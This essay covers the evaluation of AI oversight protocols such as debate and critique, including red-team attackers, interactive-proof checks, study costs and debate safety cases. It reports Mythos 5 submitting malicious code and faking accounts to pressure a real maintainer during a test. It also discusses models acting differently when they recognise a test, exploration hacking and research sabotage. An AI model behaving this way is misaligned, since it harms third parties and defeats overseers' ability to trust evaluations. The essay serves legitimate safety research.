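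How attackers are paid also affects their effort. A flat fee per session rewards them for finishing quickly. A prize for the first success gives them no reason to look for a second, so the evaluator learns that the protocol has at least one weakness but not how many. Hourly pay with a bonus for each distinct strategy that works on new questions would avoid both problems but cost more.

A red-teaming result can go out of date even if nobody changes the protocol. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) models attackers' chance of success as a function of the time they spend, with one curve for a system with safeguards and a steeper one for the same system without them. If someone releases a general way to bypass the safeguards, attackers keep the progress they have made and continue along the steeper curve. A judge could likewise become easier to fool once people share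 a dishonest argument that works on it.

Replacing the judge model, rewording its instructions or using stronger debaters can also invalidate an old result. Rerunning the attacks that worked before is a useful check that takes little effort, but those attacks are a fixed set, so the evaluator also needs attackers who study the new version of the protocol.

### Models that recognise a test

Red-teaming a model can also fail if the model recognises the test and behaves differently. During a UK AISI hacking exercise in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. UK AISI's account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), reports that no real-world harm resulted.

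In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises to find out how common such behaviour is. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise in 60% of runs. Among the newer Claude models, Opus 5 did so in 1%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none.

Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether the newer Claude models attacked less because they were better aligned or because they recognised the test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but named alignment testing as a purpose in 45% when the researchers asked afterwards. The newer Claude models recognised the purpose much more often.

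Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse. GPT-6 Astra attacked in 32% of runs, but in 89% it stated that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it might have behaved differently if it had thought they were real. In Anthropic's simulation of the incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. These failures still matter, because Mythos 5 had also described its real targets as simulated.

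A model can deliver no attacks for several reasons. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 delivered one, but GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, while Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5 might therefore deliver attacks in an environment with fewer obstacles.

Asking a model what is acceptable doesn't solve the problem, because its answers can make it look much safer than it is. Järviniemi and colleagues resumed the original task from a summary with up to 16 added pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With more evidence, Mythos 5 more often answered correctly that an attack would harm a real person, but it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions.

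Whether a model recognizes an oversight test matters more for a consultant that chooses its own answer or a critic that is free to concede than for a debater that experimenters have told to lie. The consultant or critic might be honest only while it suspects a test, whereas the instruction to lie already reveals the test to the debater. A model judge might also check arguments more carefully if the debate resembles a published experiment.

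An evaluator can ask each model afterwards what it thought the session was for, and report separately the sessions in which it suspected a test. If a model suspected a test in 240 of 300 sessions and never misbehaved, only the other 60 are clear evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use, and the upper limit on its rate of misbehaviour rises from 1% to about 5%. Even 5% may be too low, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

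## Putting together an evaluation that could replace a static benchmark

An evaluator who wants evidence from fresh exchanges, trained players, human judges and adaptive attackers should start with the steps that need the fewest resources, because these can rule out a protocol before the later steps begin.

Suppose a developer plans to train a coding model on the verdicts of a weaker model judge. On real projects nobody will have an answer key, so people will check a sample of the verdicts. The developer wants to know whether to add a critic that argues against each solution.

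### The design in order

The evaluator begins by writing down the claim and the results that would count against it. Here, the claim might be that a model trained with a critic solves more programming problems at the end of training than a model trained without one, and that people who read the exchanges can still tell right solutions from wrong ones. Specifying the end of training stops the evaluator from later choosing whichever point in training looks best. The evaluator should also state the smallest difference that would change the developer's decision, because that determines how large the study must be.

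The evaluator next assembles a task bank. Competition programming problems suit this example because hidden test cases show whether a solution works. The evaluator divides the problems into a public part, for tuning instructions and training players, and a secret part, for the final measurements. Publishing a cryptographic hash (a short code that changes if anyone edits the file) of the secret part lets outsiders confirm later that the evaluator didn't swap the questions. Before continuing, the evaluator checks that the judge can't already assess most solutions alone and that the critic can assess them better.

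The example compares three protocols. In the baseline, a form of open consultancy, the judge reads a solution and the model's explanation of it. The second protocol adds a critique, and the third adds a critique and a rebuttal. The baseline model may use as many tokens as the longest debate. Judges only read, so people and the model judge can assess identical exchanges, but the effect of letting judges ask questions goes untested. Half of the solutions judged are right and half are wrong, so that judges' accuracy doesn't change merely because the model has become better at programming.

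The evaluator then raises the optimisation pressure in stages, starting with untrained players, moving to best-of-N selection and ending with players trained against the judge. The model judge gives the verdicts at every stage. If it accepts many more wrong solutions under best-of-N than in the first stage, the evaluator can replace it or drop the protocol before training any players.

People judge exchanges only at the first and last stages. Their verdicts show how accurate people are and whether the model judge still agrees with them after training. But the players have trained against the model judge, so high human accuracy at the last stage doesn't show how accurately people would judge a player that had learned to fool them.

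Adaptive attackers partly fill this gap. They use the protocol that performed best, practising on public questions with human judges and then trying their strategies on secret questions with new judges.

When the study ends, the evaluator publishes the instructions, every configuration tried, the costs and the transcripts. The evaluator should withhold transcripts from the secret part until it retires those questions, since developers could train on them. It also needs to update the opponents, perhaps once a year and whenever a clearly stronger model comes out. Otherwise the score will measure the protocol against opponents weaker than the ones it has to withstand.

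### What it would cost

Distinguishing 84% accuracy from 74% takes about 260 independent verdicts per condition. Three protocols at two stages make six conditions, so the evaluator needs 1,560 human verdicts, or 520 hours at 20 minutes each. The evaluator could recruit 260 people and have each judge one exchange in every condition, with a different problem each time. Each person would work for two hours, and no condition would contain two verdicts from the same person.

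In the table, people's time costs $17.50 per 20 minutes, the rate Recchia and colleagues paid. Computing costs are based on prices from the best-of-N experiment without rebuttals and from the debate training run with a small open model.

| Item | Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Human verdicts | 520 hours | $27,300 |
| Best-of-N selection | 100 problems at $24 each | $2,400 |
| Training | 9 runs of 600 steps, at $250 per 100 steps | $13,500 |
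| Judges for the attackers | 600 sessions, or 200 hours | $10,500 |
| Attackers | 20 people for 20 hours each | $21,000 |
| Total | | $74,700 |

Staff salaries, recruitment and failed training runs would add to this cost. People who can read difficult code would probably charge more than those freelancers did, and training a frontier model would cost far more than training a small one. In this example, people's time makes up almost four-fifths of the total, so cheaper computing alone wouldn't make the evaluation cheap.

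The study is also less likely than it seems to detect a change in debate's advantage during training. The evaluator has to subtract the baseline result from the debate result before and after training, then compare the two differences, so the noise from all four conditions adds up. With 260 verdicts per condition, the evaluator would have only about an even chance of detecting a ten-point change. An 80% chance would require about 510 per condition, which would roughly double the cost of the human verdicts.

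### Existing proposals for interactive tests

Researchers already build many interactive tests, mostly to measure what models can do. Wang (2026), in *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, used a language model to classify 14,767 papers that introduce or update benchmarks. The share with interactive tests rose from 9.5% in the first eight months of 2024 to 28.2% in the same months of 2026. The share with a fixed collection of questions, tasks or starting points stayed at about 95%.

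In the 2026 group, nearly nine in ten papers with interactive tests also had a fixed collection. Asuka-Bench, for example, has 50 fixed web-development tasks but lets an agent revise its work after feedback from a browser. An evaluator can therefore keep a fixed set of questions while letting the transcripts vary.

Less encouragingly for oversight, the survey also found that the share of papers using people to score answers fell from 9.8% to 4.7%, while the share using language models rose from 25.8% to 40.3%. Wang checked whether a sample of the papers belonged in the survey, but not how accurately the model had classified their designs, so small differences may only reflect classification errors.

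*Interactive Benchmarks* uses puzzles and mathematics problems in which a model questions a judge that knows the answer and replies truthfully. The designers kept only puzzles that should require interaction, and all six models scored 0% when they had to answer without asking anything. Someone evaluating an oversight protocol could run a similar check by asking the judge for a verdict without the exchange.

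For the mathematics problems, the designers compared interaction with repeated independent attempts that used a similar number of tokens. One interactive run by Qwen3-max used about 15,800 tokens, the same as eight ordinary attempts. This count leaves out the judge's tokens, which an oversight study should include because the judge's effort usually limits oversight. The larger problem is that the judge knows everything and the model has no reason to deceive it. A high score shows that the model asks useful questions, but not that a weaker judge could catch it lying.

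Xuan and colleagues classify interactive tests by what the system interacts with (tools, users, other agents or a mixture) and by what the evaluator scores. They find that many tests record a whole interaction but score only its outcome, and that few measure whether a system recovers from its mistakes. Debate experiments that report only the final verdict have the same weakness, because they can't show whether a misled judge recovered after a rebuttal.

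However, neither part of this classification covers how strongly the players have trained to win. A debate between untrained models and one between models trained against the judge could be classified the same way, although the results might be opposite.

### Proving a guarantee and measuring its inputs

Training opponents can't show that no better opponent exists. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* instead proves a limit that holds whatever the model does, and measures only the quantities that limit depends on.

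In its protocol, a person reviews a claim through a series of small checks. The person rejects the claim as soon as a check fails and accepts it once enough checks have passed. Let *q* be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check when the person carries it out correctly, and let *c* be the lowest probability that the person does so. In the worst case, a false claim passes every check that the person gets wrong, so its chance of passing one check is at most:

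*q̄* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

A false claim passes *n* checks with probability at most *q̄*ⁿ, even if the model adapts its answers during the review. A true claim passes them all with probability at least (*ac*)ⁿ, where *a* is the lowest probability that an honest model supplies what a check requires.

Matrix multiplication is one case where *q* can be derived. A model claims that the product of two tables of numbers **A** and **B** is **C**. The person picks a random list *t* of zeros and ones and compares **A**(**B***t*) with **C***t*, which takes much less arithmetic than multiplying the tables. If **C** is wrong, *t* has at least one entry for which, whatever the other entries are, at most one of its two values makes the results match. A wrong product therefore passes at most half the time, so *q* = 0.5. Training doesn't help the model cheat, because the person draws *t* after the model has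 committed to **C**.

The next table shows how many such checks are needed to accept at most 5% of false claims, assuming an honest model always answers adequately (*a* = 1).

| Person checks correctly (*c*) | *q̄* | Checks needed | False claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.505 | 5 | 3.3% | 95% |
| 95% | 0.525 | 5 | 4.0% | 77% |
| 90% | 0.550 | 6 | 2.8% | 53% |
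| 80% | 0.600 | 6 | 4.7% | 26% |

Careless checking causes errors mostly on true claims, because each extra check gives the person another chance to reject one by mistake.

Many tasks have much weaker checks. In another example from the paper, a conference organiser checks whether a schedule meets 100 requirements by testing one at random in each round. If the schedule breaks one requirement, a correct check misses it 99% of the time. With *c* at 90%, the organiser would need 332 passed checks to reach the 5% limit, so checking all 100 requirements would be quicker. The organiser may also follow up on suspicious answers, but the proof doesn't count any extra benefit from those questions.

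The guarantee is attractive because evaluators don't have to guess what a trained opponent would do. But it depends on *c*, and the paper's values of *c* for people are assumptions. An average success rate wouldn't be enough, because *c* has to hold even when a model presents accurate records in a confusing way to cause mistakes. Measuring *c* would therefore take an adversarial experiment with people, though a narrower one than a test of a whole debate.

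Which method looks better can depend on the assumed values. In one comparison, a method must accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones. Five small checks meet both targets, with limits of 3.3% and 91.1%. A person who multiplies the matrices directly misses the first target, at 6.2%, but would meet both, at 3.4% and 96.6%, if direct multiplication were half as mentally demanding as the paper assumes.

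The approach also works only for claims that someone can break into checks with a known chance of exposing an error. Nobody has such checks for why Pashkov sold guns to the Cubans, or for whether a research project was well designed.

Free questioning has no comparable guarantee. In simulations for the same paper, Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 about its answers without following prescribed checks. On GPQA's science questions, Haiku accepted without revision 15% of Sonnet's wrong first answers and 67% of the right ones. On a harder set, Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 32% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones, so its approval was not evidence that an answer was right.

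When the researchers told Sonnet to defend wrong answers to the science questions, Haiku accepted only 6% to 9% of them. Haiku accepted Sonnet's unintentional mistakes more often, perhaps because they occurred on harder questions. An evaluator who tested only the wrong answers Sonnet was told to defend would have underestimated how often Haiku accepts wrong answers.

The paper proposes a human study that would separate the benefit of small checks from the benefit of interaction. One group would review a claim as a whole, another would make small checks using a fixed file of evidence, and a third would make the same checks using evidence that the model supplies on request. Comparing the last two groups would show how much interaction adds when the evidence is the same.

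### Reproducibility, cost and comparability

Anyone who runs the same judge on a fixed dataset gets nearly the same score, but live evaluations are harder to reproduce. The players' outputs are partly random, two training runs can produce different models, and companies withdraw old models. If a second team gets a different result, it may not know whether the players, the judges or chance caused the difference.

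Other researchers can still reproduce the estimate within its margin of error, as they do in experiments with people. To make this possible, the evaluator has to publish the settings, repeat each training run and include some players whose weights anyone can download.

Comparing protocols from different studies is harder. If two teams train their own opponents, one protocol may score lower only because its opponent was better at deceiving judges. A shared set of saved opponents helps. Suppose judges' accuracy falls from 84% to 76% after an evaluator replaces the opponents with new ones. If accuracy against the old opponents is still 83%, the new ones probably caused the drop. If it is also 76% against the old opponents, the judges or the questions have probably changed. Each shared opponent adds another condition to run, and developers may tune their protocols to beat it, so the evaluator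 still needs new opponents.

Cost will limit how often anyone runs the full design. Renewing only the last stage requires new training, new attacks and 780 human verdicts, which take 260 hours and cost about $13,700. Recorded exchanges are good enough for many smaller decisions, such as which judge models to rule out. The full evaluation makes more sense before a developer trains an important model on a protocol's verdicts or uses the protocol to argue that a system is safe.

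### The four claims of a debate safety case

In a safety case, a developer argues, with evidence, that a system is safe to use for a particular purpose. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by faking results. The agent works in an isolated data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends out a report. The developers then reset the data centre. They train the agent through debate both before and during its use.

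The argument rests on four claims, and even a successful evaluation would support some of them much better than others.

| Claim | What the evaluation contributes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The system has learned to play the debate game about as well as possible | Training curves, matches between early and late players, and attackers' attempts to find better strategies | Whether the system is avoiding strategies it doesn't want training to reinforce |
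| A system that plays this well rarely gives wrong answers | Accuracy at the end of training on questions with known answers | Questions without an answer key, and mistakes that most people share |
| The error rate stays low during use | Repeated tests with new questions and opponents | Whether continued training keeps up with new kinds of work |
| The remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm | An estimate of the error rate | How few bad actions sabotage would take |

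The main threat to the first claim is exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids a winning strategy so that training never reinforces it. Its training curve could level off like that of a model with nothing left to learn. Buhl and colleagues suggest training one player further while freezing the other. If the frozen player's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that it wasn't holding back. An evaluator with a working training set-up could add this test with one more training run, but Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to rule out exploration hacking reliably.

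For the second claim, they imagine a process that explores every possible argument and counterargument and has a simulated human judge assess every path. Running this process would take far too much computation, so they would need a proof that debate gives nearly the same answers, along with evidence that the process is usually right. Studies of human judges can provide some of that evidence but not the proof.

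They also can't yet rule out obfuscated arguments, whose flaws neither debater can find. In an online comment, Irving, who co-wrote the safety case, said that later oversight experiments had been too underpowered to detect the problem. Its absence from their results is therefore little reassurance.

Whether the remaining errors could do serious harm depends on how many bad actions that harm requires. If the agent takes 1,000 actions in a session and 1% of them are bad, it will take ten bad actions on average. That might be tolerable if sabotage requires 50 coordinated actions, but not if it requires five. Even if an evaluator found no errors in 260 answers, the true error rate could be as high as 1.1%, or about 11 bad actions per session. This calculation assumes that the test questions resemble the agent's real work.

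Buhl and colleagues conclude that the overall argument is not strong with current techniques. It also applies only where a few mistakes can't do great damage, and they don't expect that to be true of the most dangerous systems.

### Stronger systems and errors that occur together

The safety case assumes a system only slightly more capable than people. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can align a system far beyond that level. In August 2026, Irving debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, at the ILIAD III conference. *Transcript*, by the LessWrong user gustaf (2026), records Yudkowsky's opening position that aligning superintelligence is roughly beyond the reach of current human institutions or any much like them. Irving indicated that he strongly disagreed.

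Evaluating existing systems can't show whether a protocol will still work when the players become much more capable than the judge. The protocol could pass every test with the strongest players available and still fail later, and extrapolating from smaller gaps in ability has given only rough estimates.

The podcaster Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano, who proposed debate with Irving, thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will find a solution, but people would then need to know whether it was sound.

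Irving sees a serious difficulty there too. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), which he co-authored, argues that AI research agents could produce a convincing but badly mistaken case that the next model is safe, even if none of them is trying to sabotage the work. So Irving's disagreement with Yudkowsky doesn't seem to rest on confidence in existing protocols.

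Training on human approval removes the mistakes people notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents may also make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for. Because many agents share the same weights and training data, they may all make the same mistake.

Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten papers depend on the same assumption about how models behave, and that assumption has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that all ten conclusions are unsupported is at least 5%.

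The same caution applies to the evaluation assembled here. Its human verdicts, model verdicts, training results and attacks all use the same task bank and answer key, so they are not fully independent evidence. If the hidden test cases miss a certain kind of bug, all the results could be wrong in the same direction. Repeating part of the study in another subject area, with a judge from a different model family, would reduce this risk but cost more.

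Debate doesn't yet solve the problem either. It usually breaks a claim into parts that together logically imply it, whereas a safety judgement combines many uncertain findings whose errors may be correlated. Bowkis and colleagues say existing protocols don't handle such combinations well.

Bowkis and colleagues propose some tasks that could help researchers study this. A model could forecast related events, and would be overconfident if it treated them as independent. To test research judgement, experimenters could use projects that finished after the model's training data ends, so that they know the outcome and the model doesn't. One team could also prompt a model to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, helped by AI agents, tries to find them.
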